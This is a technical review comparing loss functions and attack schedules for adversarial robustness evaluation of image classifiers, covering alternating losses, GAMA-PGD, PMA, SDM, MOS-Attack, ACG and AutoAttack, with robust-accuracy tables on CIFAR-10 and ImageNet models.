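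The single-loss runs used a fixed step size and no momentum, so they may have stalled for reasons unrelated to the loss. APGD addresses both problems, and the three-stage attack still ended about one point below the better of APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR, on average across the 15 CIFAR-10 models. It also beat an untargeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, on all 15.

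Other researchers have since found similar gains on newer models. Xie and colleagues ran an alternating attack on 29 leading models, and it lowered robust accuracy 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points further than the best of three PGD attacks, which used the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses.

### Two losses, or the switch between them?

An alternating attack differs from a single-loss attack in that it uses a second loss and carries the altered image over from one loss to the next. To separate these effects, Antoniou and colleagues compared alternation with a union that gave each loss 50 steps from the clean image. They also tried weighted sums of cross-entropy and the margin. The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues, a wide residual network from Zhang and colleagues (2020), and the average across all 15 CIFAR-10 models.

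| Attack, 100 steps in total | Engstrom | Zhang 2020 | Mean of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.24 | 66.67 | 58.47 |
| Margin | 52.59 | 60.40 | 56.95 |
| Weighted sum, γ = 0.25 | 51.59 | 63.88 | 57.09 |
| Weighted sum, γ = 0.75 | 52.30 | 60.86 | 56.87 |
| Union, 50 steps each | 50.75 | 60.14 | 56.08 |
| Alternation, 50 steps each | 50.29 | 59.78 | 55.80 |

Most of the benefit comes from using two losses rather than from alternating between them. The union beat the better single loss by 0.77 points on average, even though each of its runs was half as long. Alternation gained another 0.28 points and beat the union on all 15 models. Antoniou and colleagues attribute this further gain to the second stage's better starting point. They didn't compare alternation with a union of two full 100-step runs.

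The two weighted sums did worse than the union on every model. One beat the better single loss on six of the 15 models and the other on nine, usually by a small amount. According to the paper, γ is the weight on cross-entropy, but the labels are probably reversed. On the Zhang network, the sum with γ = 0.75 behaved almost like the margin alone, and the sum with γ = 0.25 was closer to cross-entropy. The other models with a large gap between the two losses show the same pattern. Either way, the best weight depends on which loss suits the model, and the attacker doesn't know that in advance, which is also the problem with choosing a single loss.

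The order of the stages also matters. Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss was better than the reverse on all 15 models, by about 0.4 points on average. On the Engstrom network, accuracy under attack was 50.29% with this order and 50.95% with the reverse. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy moves the image away from the true class without targeting a particular rival class, and the margin loss then pushes it toward the strongest rival. In the reverse order, the attack finishes on cross-entropy, which can move the image away from a misclassification.

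But even the worse order beat the better single loss, so changing the loss seems to help whichever comes first. Antoniou and colleagues measured how far the image moved at each step on three networks. With one loss, the movements shrank as the search settled down, while with several, they jumped at each switch and then shrank again. This is consistent with the idea that switching frees a stalled search, but the researchers measured only movement, and a larger movement doesn't necessarily lead to an error.

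### An extra term that fades out

An earlier attack, GAMA-PGD, changes its loss gradually instead of all at once. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, have it maximise

```
p_wrong − p_y + λ × ‖ p(x_adv) − p(x) ‖²
```

Here p_y is the probability of the true class and p_wrong is the highest probability of any wrong class. The last term is the squared distance between the model's class probabilities for the altered image and those for the clean one. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to 0 over the first 25 of 100 steps. For the remaining 75 steps, the attack maximizes only p_wrong − p_y.

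At first, the objective mostly rewards any change in the model's output. The gradient of the extra term weights each class by how much its probability has already changed, so a class whose probability has started to rise gets pushed up further, much as it would with momentum. At the clean image nothing has changed yet and this gradient is zero, which is one reason to start from random noise, as GAMA-PGD does. According to Sriramanan and colleagues, the extra term helps by smoothing out small bumps in the loss early on. Removing it before the end restores the real objective.

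Their ablation suggests that the extra term did only part of the work. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a single run of 100 steps gave these robust accuracies:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61 |
| Margin between logits | 54.19 |
| Margin between probabilities | 53.94 |
| Margin between probabilities, plus the extra term | 53.73 |
| Full GAMA-PGD | 53.29 |

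Replacing cross-entropy with the margin between probabilities gained 1.67 points, and adding the extra term gained 0.21. Sriramanan and colleagues also credit the attack's initial noise, which changes every colour value by plus or minus ε.

The extra term helps only if it fades out early enough in the attack. On a network trained with the paper's own defence, robust accuracy was 48.40% without the term and 47.76% when it faded over 25 steps. When it faded over all 100 steps, robust accuracy was 50.64%, so the attack was weaker than without the term. That network was trained with a similar term, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other networks. But the term also didn't help in 10-step attacks on the TRADES network, where its weight stayed constant (54.96% with it and 54.87% without).

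Antoniou and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for GAMA-PGD's success, which is that it also switches losses. At a weight of 50, the extra term dominates, so the attack starts on one loss and ends on another. To test this, they ran their own three-stage attack with GAMA-PGD's step-size schedule. The three-stage attack did better on 11 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, tied on two and lost on two by at most 0.04 points. Most of the differences were tiny, but it led by 1.10 points on the Zhang network.

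So an attack can match GAMA-PGD without its special term. This doesn't prove that the two attacks work for the same reason, and Antoniou and colleagues say the question needs more experiments. The two explanations also overlap. Putting cross-entropy first works better, whereas the order of the stages wouldn't matter if every change of loss were equally good at freeing a stuck search. This advantage fits Sriramanan and colleagues' view that an attack should begin with an easier objective and end with the true one.

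### A single loss that acts as a combination

The first two terms of GAMA-PGD's loss are the probability margin, which Xie and colleagues later studied as a loss in its own right. Its gradient, like that of the logit margin, combines the gradients of untargeted cross-entropy, which is the usual kind, and a targeted kind that rises as a chosen wrong class becomes more probable. The derivation shows how much weight each one gets:

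```
untargeted:  L_u = −log p_y        so  ∇p_y     = −p_y × ∇L_u
targeted:    L_t =  log p_wrong    so  ∇p_wrong =  p_wrong × ∇L_t

probability margin:  ∇(p_wrong − p_y) = p_y × ∇L_u + p_wrong × ∇L_t
logit margin:        ∇(z_wrong − z_y) =       ∇L_u +           ∇L_t
```

When the model is confident in the true class, p_y is much larger than p_wrong, so an attack on the probability margin mostly follows the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy. As p_wrong approaches p_y, the gradient turns towards that of the logit margin, and the two point in the same direction when the probabilities are equal. The loss therefore shifts from cross-entropy to the margin by itself, in the same order that worked best for alternation.

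The effect shows up in how a loss treats the weaker wrong classes. For a case with three classes, the table gives the share of the upward push on the two wrong logits that goes to the weaker one.

| Probabilities, true class first | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 40% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 27% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 18% | 0% | 0% |

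In Xie and colleagues' tests, the probability margin beat the standard losses by much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. With PGD, its lead averaged about 1.3 points on ImageNet and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The weights inside the loss don't need careful tuning. On six models, multiplying p_wrong by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points, and a factor of 0.75 did as well as 1 or slightly better on most of them.

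Explicit switching was still better, so a blend that adjusts itself evidently doesn't replace a separate first stage. The alternating attack beat the plain probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, by about half a point on average. The exception was an ImageNet system that mixes the outputs of several classifiers, where the probability margin won by 0.09 points.

### Switching to a better loss

Xie and colleagues' strongest single attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), uses both ideas. Its two-stage scheme comes from an earlier attack, margin decomposition. For the first 25 of 100 steps, PMA maximises only one part of the probability margin, either p_wrong or −p_y, and for the other 75 it maximises the whole margin. The two parts alternate across restarts, but the main experiments use only one run, for which the published algorithm uses −p_y.

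PMA is closer to ordinary alternation than its description suggests. Whenever cross-entropy rises, −p_y rises too, so their gradients have the same signs, and an attack that uses only the signs takes the same step with either loss. In effect, PMA runs cross-entropy for 25 steps and then switches to the probability margin.

PMA beat the alternating attack on all 29 models, by 0.18 points on average. PMA takes 100 steps and AutoAttack takes 4,900, but PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

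The timing of the switch hardly matters. Moving it between step 15 and step 35 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points on five of the six models that Xie and colleagues checked. Splitting the 100 steps among several restarts made the attack weaker. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 67.72% with one run and 68.18% with five shorter runs.

The optimiser matters much more. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models using Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, instead of sign steps. All the attacks became weaker, and PMA fell behind alternation on all six models. The same CIFAR-10 network had 71.90% robust accuracy under PMA and 68.83% under alternation. They may not have tuned Adam for each attack, but the result shows that the ranking of the losses depends on the optimiser.

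The choice of loss can also matter more on unfamiliar images. Xie and colleagues attacked five ImageNet models on a million photographs from the web. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. PMA's robustness estimates were 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than those from PGD with cross-entropy.

### Five stages instead of two

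*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same pattern. Its attack, Sequential Difference Maximization, first lowers the probability of the true class, so under an L∞ budget this stage also takes the same steps as cross-entropy. Four more stages use the probability margin divided by a quantity that changes from stage to stage. This divisor is meant to push down the second most probable class, then the third, and so on, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong class. The attack then repeats the cycle from the resulting image.

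They were motivated by the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors, which they document on real networks. In one CIFAR-10 case, PGD produced an image with a cross-entropy of 1.196 that the model still classified correctly, giving the true class a probability of 30% and the next most likely class 20%. Another attack changed the same photograph within the same budget and fooled the model with a cross-entropy of only 1.057. On one ResNet-18, PGD with cross-entropy failed on 190 images where a margin attack succeeded. On average, PGD's versions of those images had higher cross-entropy than the margin attack's. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190.

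Another of their results helps show whether one staged run can replace a union of attacks. On a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, they ran each attack for 500 steps. PGD with cross-entropy broke 56.55% of the images, the margin attack broke 56.28%, and the two together broke 58.12%. SDM alone broke 58.79%, more than the union, with half their combined steps. This is good evidence that a staged attack can find errors that neither standard loss finds in a run of the same length, although it comes from one network and SDM also uses new losses in its later stages.

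Liu and colleagues' main comparison is less informative. They report that SDM beat APGD by an average of 4.23 points across four defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, but the margin attack also beat APGD on three of those four networks. SDM's lead over the best of PGD, APGD and the margin attack on each network is 1.57 points. In their results, APGD was slightly ahead of SDM on CIFAR-10 at L∞ budgets of 16/255 and above, although they write that SDM was strongest at every budget. They didn't test SDM against the alternating attack or PMA, so it's unclear whether five stages are better than two.

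### One loss that nearly matches alternation

The strongest evidence against the need for several losses is Xie and colleagues' result for a baseline called MIFPE (Minimizing Floating-Point Error). *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes MIFPE as a loss designed to reduce the harm that rounding errors do to gradient-based attacks.

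PGD with this one loss came within 0.2 points of the alternating attack on 28 of the 29 models and was 0.03 points worse on average. The exception was again the ImageNet system that mixes classifiers, where MIFPE left 62.53% robust accuracy and alternation left 59.29%. Fixing one numerical fault therefore gave almost the same scores on nearly every model as switching losses halfway through the attack.

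Alternation may mainly make up for weaknesses in how the standard losses guide a search. Equal scores don't prove this, because the two attacks may break different images. But showing that a model needs several losses requires comparing them with the best single loss available, which usually isn't cross-entropy. Switching can still help when one loss happens to suit a model badly, as with the mixed classifier.

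### Searching for a loss automatically

Researchers designed all these losses by hand. In *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, Xia, Li and Li (2021) used a program to search for better ones. The program starts with 100 random formulas built from the logits, the true label, the numbers 0 and 1, and twelve operations such as addition and logarithms. It scores each formula by how often a 10-step PGD attack using it succeeds on 1,000 images. It then selects the better formulas, swaps or changes parts of them, and repeats this for 50 generations.

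On ten robust models, the best formulas gave robust accuracies 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, the margin and DLR. The search isn't dependable, since on one network only nine of 15 attempts found a formula that beat the hand-made losses. But when Xia and colleagues simplified five of the formulas and tried them on seven models that the search had never used, the formulas still gained 0.8 to 2.4 points.

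One of the five is

```
exp( −max( softmax( z + 2 × softmax(5z) ) ) )
```

where z is the list of logits and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The formula doesn't contain the true label. It rises as the model becomes less confident in whichever class it currently prefers, and it is highest when the model is completely undecided. By the standard of a perfect search, this is a bad loss, because its highest point need not be an error. But while the model is still right, the class it prefers is the true one, and lowering that class is what the attacker wants. The formula's success is another sign that a loss can be useful because it is easy to climb, even if its peak is in the wrong place.

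The search also takes far more computation than the attacks it competes with. Fifty generations of 100 formulas, each tested for 10 steps on 1,000 images, could take as much computation as 50 ordinary attacks of 100 steps on the full CIFAR-10 test set. That may be worthwhile for a formula that people can reuse on many models, but it's a lot of computation for evaluating a single model. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searches more broadly, over attacks and losses together. Its options include untargeted losses, targeted losses and the difference between the two, most of which it can compute from either logits or probabilities.

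Alternating losses gets close to the searched formulas without the work of a search. On two CIFAR-10 networks that both Xia and colleagues and Antoniou and colleagues tested, the best searched formulas left robust accuracies of 51.31% and 56.32%, while cross-entropy followed by the margin and DLR losses left 51.41% and 56.42%.

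## Does optimising many losses jointly beat running them one at a time?

Joint optimisation finds about as many errors as separate runs with the same losses. It easily beats an attack that uses only cross-entropy, but most of that advantage seems to come from its choice of losses. It may need less compute than eight separate runs, although on the one network that allows a comparison, a simpler attack has since done slightly better with even less compute.

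The main evidence comes from MOS-Attack (Multi-Objective Set-based Attack), which Guo and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025. The attack makes several altered copies of a photograph and optimises them together so that each loss is high on at least one copy.

### Pareto optimality

Guo and colleagues treat each loss as a separate objective. Usually no single image maximises every loss, so they look for the best compromises. An altered image is Pareto optimal if no other image within the budget scores at least as high on every loss and higher on at least one. The Pareto set contains all such images, and the Pareto front is the set of their scores.

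A Pareto optimal image does not necessarily fool the model. In the earlier three-class example, image A had a cross-entropy of 0.916 and a margin of −0.288, while image B had 0.799 and +0.182. If these were the only two images the attack could produce, both would be Pareto optimal, since each scores higher on one loss. But the model classifies A correctly, so only B is useful to an attacker.

An attacker therefore needs only the image with the highest margin, not the whole front. The rest of the front can help only because real searches often fail to find that image. Guo and colleagues argue that images with high values on several losses are more likely to fool the model, which is plausible but only a rule of thumb.

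### Tchebycheff decomposition

Maximising a weighted sum of the losses is the obvious way to find compromises between them, but it misses any part of the Pareto front that curves inwards, as Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Few for Many*. Suppose three images score (4, 0), (1.8, 1.8) and (0, 4) on two losses. All three are Pareto optimal. With equal weights, their averages are 2, 1.8 and 2, so the middle image is not selected. Unequal weights raise one of the other two averages above 2 and leave the middle image at 1.8, so no choice of weights selects it.

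Tchebycheff decomposition judges an image by its worst shortfall instead. The attacker sets an ideal value z_i and a weight w_i for each loss, and solves

```
minimise over x:  max over losses i of  w_i × ( z_i − L_i(x) )
```

With both ideal values at 4 and equal weights of 1, the images' largest shortfalls are 4, 2.2 and 4, so this method picks the middle image. With suitable weights, it can reach any point on the Pareto front.

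Guo and colleagues instead formulate the problem as maximising the smallest weighted distance from z_i. They still call z_i the ideal value, but an attacker wouldn't want to move away from an ideal, so in their version it has to act as a lower bound. They later set z_i to zero and drop the absolute value signs, which reduces the attack to maximising the lowest weighted loss.

They list three difficulties with using the decomposition in an attack. First, covering the front takes many images. Lin and colleagues estimate roughly k^(m−1) for m losses if each dimension of the front needs k points, so eight losses with three points per dimension would require 2,187 altered copies of every photograph. Second, each copy needs its own weights, and nobody knows in advance which weights lead to errors. Third, the maximum switches from one loss to another as the image changes, so the gradient changes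 abruptly and the search can oscillate.

### A few copies for many losses

Lin and colleagues developed a way round the first difficulty for general optimisation problems. They look for a handful of solutions, perhaps five for a hundred objectives, such that each objective has at least one solution that does well on it. Applied to attacks, with equal weights and a floor of zero, this gives the max-min objective described earlier, which takes each loss's best score across the copies and raises the lowest of these. To remove the abrupt jumps, Guo and colleagues replace the maximum and the minimum with smooth versions, where a small number μ sets how closely each one follows the original:

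```
smooth max of a_1..a_n =  μ × log( sum of exp(  a_j / μ ) )
smooth min of a_1..a_n = −μ × log( sum of exp( −a_j / μ ) )
```

Write S_i for the sum of exp(L_i(x_k)/μ) over all the copies x_1 to x_K. The smooth maximum for loss i is then μ log S_i. Putting that into the smooth minimum turns each term into exp(−log S_i), which is 1/S_i, so the whole objective becomes

```
g = −μ × log( sum over losses i of  1 / S_i )
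```

The following table works this out for two losses with μ = 1.

| Scores of the copies on the two losses | S for each loss | g | Exact max-min value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy: (2, 2) | 7.39 | 1.31 | 2 |
| Two identical copies: (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 14.78 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Two specialised copies: (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 22.80 | 2.43 | 3 |

The specialised pair scores highest, as intended, but about 0.69 of its lead over the single copy comes from having a second copy and only 0.43 from specialising. A smaller μ reduces this distortion. With μ = 0.1, the single copy scores 1.93 and the specialised pair 2.93, both close to the exact values.

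The gradient of g shows what the attack does at each step. It is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual losses, in which the weight on loss i for copy k is

```
weight = [ (1/S_i) / (sum over losses j of 1/S_j) ]  ×  [ exp( L_i(x_k)/μ ) / S_i ]
```

The first factor is large for losses on which the whole set does badly, and the second is large for the copy that already does best on that loss. The copy that scores (3, 1) gets weights of 0.44 on the first loss and 0.06 on the second, so the attack mostly pushes it further on the first loss, where it's already ahead.

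MOS-Attack is therefore a weighted sum whose weights change at every step, and it has the usual problem with scale. For a single copy with μ = 1, the three standard losses and the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, cross-entropy gets 15% of the weight, the margin 46% and DLR 39%. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the margin's share to 98%. Guo and colleagues call their framework parameter-free, but someone has to choose μ, and equal weights and a floor of zero are also choices.

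Lin and colleagues prove that, with positive weights, the best possible set under the smooth objective contains only Pareto optimal solutions. In a test that used five solutions to minimise 128 random quadratic functions, the value on the worst-served function averaged 0.19 with smoothing and 0.49 without it. For a neural network, though, gradient ascent may not find the best set, so the guarantee weakens to Pareto stationarity, which means that some weighted average of the gradients is zero. An image like A can satisfy both guarantees, so neither ensures that an attack causes errors.

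If the attack has as many copies as losses, the ideal result is one copy at the peak of each loss. Perfect separate runs would produce the same set, so even in theory joint optimisation can't beat them at its own objective. It can only reach a similar result with fewer copies or improve an imperfect search.

### The eight losses

The full version, MOS-8, combines four losses that researchers designed by hand with four that Xia and colleagues' search program found.

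| Loss | What makes it rise | Uses the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A less probable true class | Yes |
| Margin | A smaller lead for the true class in logits | Yes |
| DLR | The same, relative to a second gap between logits | Yes |
| Boosted cross-entropy | A less probable true class and a more probable strongest rival | Yes |
| Searched loss 1 | Probabilities closer to the highest one | No |
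| Searched loss 2 | Less confidence in the top class | No |
| Searched loss 3 | A mixture of transformed logits and the true label | Yes |
| Searched loss 4 | A larger squared distance between an adjusted prediction and the true label | Yes |

Boosted cross-entropy is −log(p_y) − log(1 − p_wrong), where p_wrong is the probability of the strongest wrong class. The second term partly corrects the fault in ordinary cross-entropy. On the earlier pair of images, the boosted loss is 1.27 for A and 1.58 for B, so the misclassified image, B, has the higher loss.

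The printed formula for searched loss 1 sums exp(10 × p_j / p_max) over all the classes, where p_max is the highest probability. The top class alone contributes exp(10), or about 22,026, so the loss can never be lower than that, while most of the other losses are usually in single digits. An objective that raises the lowest loss would almost never act on this one, so unless the code rescales it, MOS-8 is in effect optimising seven losses.

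### Results on 17 models

Guo and colleagues tested 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks from RobustBench, with the usual L∞ budgets. They used 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet, and ran every attack for 50 steps. MOS-8 uses the same momentum and step-size rules as APGD, but applies them to the whole set of copies.

The table gives average success rates. One pass is one forward and backward run of the network on one copy. Extra losses add almost no computation because all eight depend on the same logits. Each extra copy adds 50 passes.

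| Attack | Passes per photograph | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy, five restarts | 250 | 36.00 | 65.94 |
| MOS-8, one copy | 50 | 38.33 | 68.46 |
| MOS-8, five copies | 250 | 38.56 | 68.72 |
| Eight APGD attacks, one per loss | 400 | 38.54 | 68.78 |

With five copies, MOS-8 beat cross-entropy on every network, by 1.85 to 3.78 points. Even one copy was enough to beat five restarts of cross-entropy on all 17. (Four of the differences printed in the paper don't match the success rates beside them. For one ResNet-50, the paper gives 3.49 points where subtraction gives 2.19. The differences here come from the success rates.)

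MOS-8 with five copies beat the eight separate attacks on ten networks and did worse on seven. The differences ranged from 0.20 points behind to 0.14 points ahead, and averaged about 0.001 points across all 17 networks. MOS-8's average lead on CIFAR-10 was about two photographs in 10,000, while on ImageNet it was behind by about three in 5,000.

Cross-entropy is a weak baseline, so beating it is weak evidence that joint optimisation helps. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, ran APGD with the margin loss on what appear to be 16 of the same networks. On the 11 that use CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss raised the success rate by 2.1 points on average, compared with 2.6 for MOS-8. On ImageNet, the margin loss gained only 0.9 points, compared with 2.8 for MOS-8. The comparison is rough because Yamamura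 and colleagues used 100 steps and Guo and colleagues used 50. Still, on CIFAR-10, an attacker could have got most of the improvement just by switching to the margin loss, which is also a standard loss.

### What were the eight separate attacks?

The near-tie with the eight separate attacks could mean two different things, because the paper describes that baseline, APGD-All, ambiguously. The text says that it "aggregates optimal outcomes" from eight attacks, which suggests a union. But the results table also lists the loss with the highest success rate beside each score, which would make more sense if the score came from the best single attack.

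If APGD-All is a union, MOS-8 reaches the same success rate with 250 passes instead of 400. This saving is useful but may be smaller in practice, because someone running the losses in turn can skip photographs on which an earlier run has already fooled the model. If the first run succeeds on 42% of them, the other seven process the remaining 58%, and the average falls to about 250 passes per photograph. A joint attack could also stop early, once any copy fools the model, so a fair comparison would need to allow both shortcuts.

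If APGD-All is the best single attack, the result is much worse for joint optimisation, because five copies would only match one ordinary 50-step run with a well-chosen loss while using five times the compute. A single copy uses the same compute as that run, and it did worse on 16 of the 17 networks, by an average of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet. The attacker would still have to find the right loss, but this wouldn't be very hard, since a searched loss was the best on every network, and either searched loss 2 or searched loss 3 was the best on 15 of the 17.

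Under either reading, the joint attack isn't clearly stronger. Guo and colleagues also ran MOS-8 with eight copies on the CIFAR-10 networks, which takes the same 400 passes as eight full runs. MOS-8 beat APGD-All on nine networks, tied on two and lost on one, with an average lead of 0.035 points.

### Forty separate runs

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues ran APGD on each CIFAR-10 network with each of the eight losses, using five restarts per loss, and kept the best result for each image across all 40 runs. They call the resulting success rate an upper bound on what the joint attack can achieve.

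With one copy, MOS-8 fell short of this figure by 0.45 points on average and 0.76 at most. With eight copies, it fell short by 0.20 points on average and 0.34 at most. The last three copies added only about 0.01 points of improvement.

The separate runs therefore fooled the networks on about 20 more photographs in every 10,000 than the joint attack with eight copies. They also used five times as much computation (2,000 passes against 400), so some of the extra errors probably come from the additional restarts. On the same networks, going from one restart to five raised the success rate of cross-entropy by 0.17 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap of about 0.2 points between the separate runs and the joint attack.

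Other attacks can exceed the 40-run figure. Yamamura and colleagues' attack, which uses only the margin loss, has higher published success rates than the 40 runs on two of the networks: 44.79% against 44.40% on a ResNet-18, and 40.18% against 39.73% on a wide residual network. The two papers may have used different versions of these networks, but if the versions were the same, a better optimiser with a single loss found errors that 40 runs with eight losses missed.

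### Do the losses help each other?

Guo and colleagues also use the joint attack to study how the losses relate. MOS-8 produces eight copies of each photograph, and they keep the ones needed to preserve the set's high scores. They then rescale the losses and check, for each loss, whether a copy scores more than 75% of the best in the set. Among the copies they kept, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet passed this threshold on all eight losses.

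They describe these patterns as synergistic, but the figures show low conflict, meaning that a copy that does well on one loss usually does well on the others too. (The 75% threshold is fairly lenient, so the real agreement may be lower.) Synergy would be a stronger result, in which optimising several losses together reaches errors that optimising each one alone does not. Low conflict explains why a single copy does nearly as well as a whole set. It also explains why combining losses gains so little, since attacks whose losses agree tend to succeed on the same photographs. Lin and colleagues designed the set-based method for problems where the objectives conflict and no single solution can satisfy them all, whereas on these networks one copy mostly satisfies every loss.

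Setting aside the copies that did well on everything, the two most common patterns divide the losses into two groups. The first group contains the four hand-designed losses and searched losses 3 and 4, and the second contains searched losses 1 and 2. The formulas in the table suggest that this is because only the losses in the first group use the true label.

Guo and colleagues used the patterns to design a smaller attack, MOS-3\*, which combines searched losses 2, 3 and 4. They compared it with MOS-3, which combines the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses. The next table shows success rates for these attacks with one copy each, alongside single runs of APGD. The margin figures come from Yamamura and colleagues, who used 100 steps.

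| Attack | Gowal 2021, CIFAR-10 | Gowal 2020, CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi 2021, CIFAR-10 | Salman 2020, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 31.43 | 31.89 | 30.45 | 59.02 |
| Margin alone | 32.25 | 33.24 | 32.28 | 58.88 |
| MOS-3 (standard losses) | 31.19 | 31.63 | 30.23 | 58.82 |
| MOS-8 | 33.33 | 33.72 | 32.79 | 60.76 |
| MOS-3\* (searched losses) | 33.51 | 33.91 | 33.03 | 60.86 |

This is probably the most informative experiment in the paper, and it weakens the case for joint optimisation. Combining the three standard losses was worse than using cross-entropy alone on all four networks. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it was also one to two points worse than using the margin alone. This is odd because the formula for a single copy gives the margin more weight than cross-entropy whenever the model is right. Running each of the three losses separately at full length and taking the union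 of the results would have avoided the problem.

The three losses chosen by search (MOS-3\*) did far better. Removing the other five losses from MOS-8 improved the one-copy attack on every network, by 0.10 to 0.24 points, so adding losses can weaken a joint attack. With three copies, MOS-3\* was within 0.1 points of MOS-8 with five copies, using 150 passes instead of 250.

Guo and colleagues take the success of MOS-3\* as confirmation that the patterns are useful for designing attacks. But MOS-3\* differs from MOS-3 both in covering both groups of losses and in using losses that were already the strongest individually, so either difference could explain its success. One could test this by adding searched loss 2 to two of the standard losses, or by comparing MOS-3\* with searched loss 2 alone. If APGD-All is the best single attack, the published results already allow the second comparison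 for three of the four networks. Searched loss 2 alone would have scored 33.50% and 33.94% on the first two, against 33.51% and 33.91% for MOS-3\* with one copy, and 61.26% against 60.86% on the ImageNet network. These results would then show no sign that combining the losses helped.

### Better search with a single loss

Changing the optimiser, like varying the losses, can make a search explore more widely. Yamamura and colleagues' Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) attack keeps the margin loss and changes only the direction of each step. Instead of using APGD's momentum, ACG adds a multiple of its previous search direction to the current gradient. It recalculates that multiple at every step from how the gradient has changed.

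ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of 64 robust networks when each attack had five restarts of 100 steps. The two take about the same time per step. A single run of ACG matched or beat five restarts of APGD on about three quarters of the networks.

ACG seems to succeed by changing which wrong class it targets. On CIFAR-10, the target class changed during the search for 42% of images with ACG and 1.4% with APGD. For 96% of the images where ACG succeeded and APGD failed, the two attacks ended up targeting different classes. A single ACG run with one loss therefore provides some of the variety that MultiTargeted gets from separate searches.

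MOS-8 with five copies beat ACG with five restarts on 13 of the 16 networks for which both have results, although ACG used twice as many passes. MOS-8 led by 0.8 to 1.3 points on ImageNet but by an average of only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10, largely because of the two networks where ACG exceeded the 40-run figure. A later version of ACG narrows the gap further. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested this version on 30 networks with one loss at a time and found robust accuracies about 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than with ACG. This improvement is larger than most of the differences between MOS-8 and the eight separate attacks.

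### A cheaper successor

In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity proposed using losses in sequence as a much simpler alternative to MOS-Attack (*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*). Their Variant A uses cross-entropy to compute the initial gradient and DLR for the main search. Variant A+ adds a few preliminary steps that push each image away from the class the model currently ranks tenth, until the tenth-ranked classes stabilise.

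They didn't run MOS-Attack, but they tested a CIFAR-10 network that Guo and colleagues also used. Both papers report 70.28% robust accuracy for it under a single run of APGD with cross-entropy, which suggests that the set-ups are comparable.

| Attack | Passes per photograph | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with DLR | 100 | 68.23 |
| MOS-8, one copy | 50 | 67.75 |
| Variant A | 100 | 67.67 |
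| APGD-All | 400 | 67.56 |
| MOS-8, five copies | 250 | 67.51 |
| Variant A+ | 100 | 67.44 |
| Union of 40 runs | 2,000 | 67.33 |

Variant A+ did slightly better than MOS-8 with five copies and used less than half the computation. The order of the losses affected the result, as it did for Antoniou and colleagues. Running DLR first and then cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 69.55%.

The one-copy version of MOS-8 finished within 0.08 points of Variant A in half as many steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used only hand-designed losses, while MOS-8 had the searched ones. A fairer test would give both attacks the same losses and 100 steps each. It should also include a single run with searched loss 3, which had the highest success rate of the eight on this network.

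## How much does each further attack add to a suite?

On most robust models, running sixteen more attacks after one strong attack lowers robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, and one well-chosen second attack can account for most of that drop. On a few models the further attacks lower it by more, and an evaluator can't tell in advance which models these are. This is the main reason to use an attack suite, a fixed collection of attacks in which an input counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

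### AutoAttack's four parts

The standard suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with fixed settings, so that an evaluator has nothing to tune.

| Attack | What it does | Length |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Climbs the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Aims at nine wrong classes, one per run | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
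| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

The first two attacks in AutoAttack differ mainly in their loss, but FAB and Square Attack search in different ways. The suite's success is therefore only partly evidence that combining losses helps.

The targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Aiming DLR at a chosen class required changing its formula. If the true class has the highest logit and the target has the third highest, the ordinary ratio becomes (z_(3) − z_(1)) / (z_(1) − z_(3)). This equals −1 however the image changes, so its gradient is zero. Croce and Hein avoid this by replacing z_(3) in the divisor with the average of the third and fourth logits.

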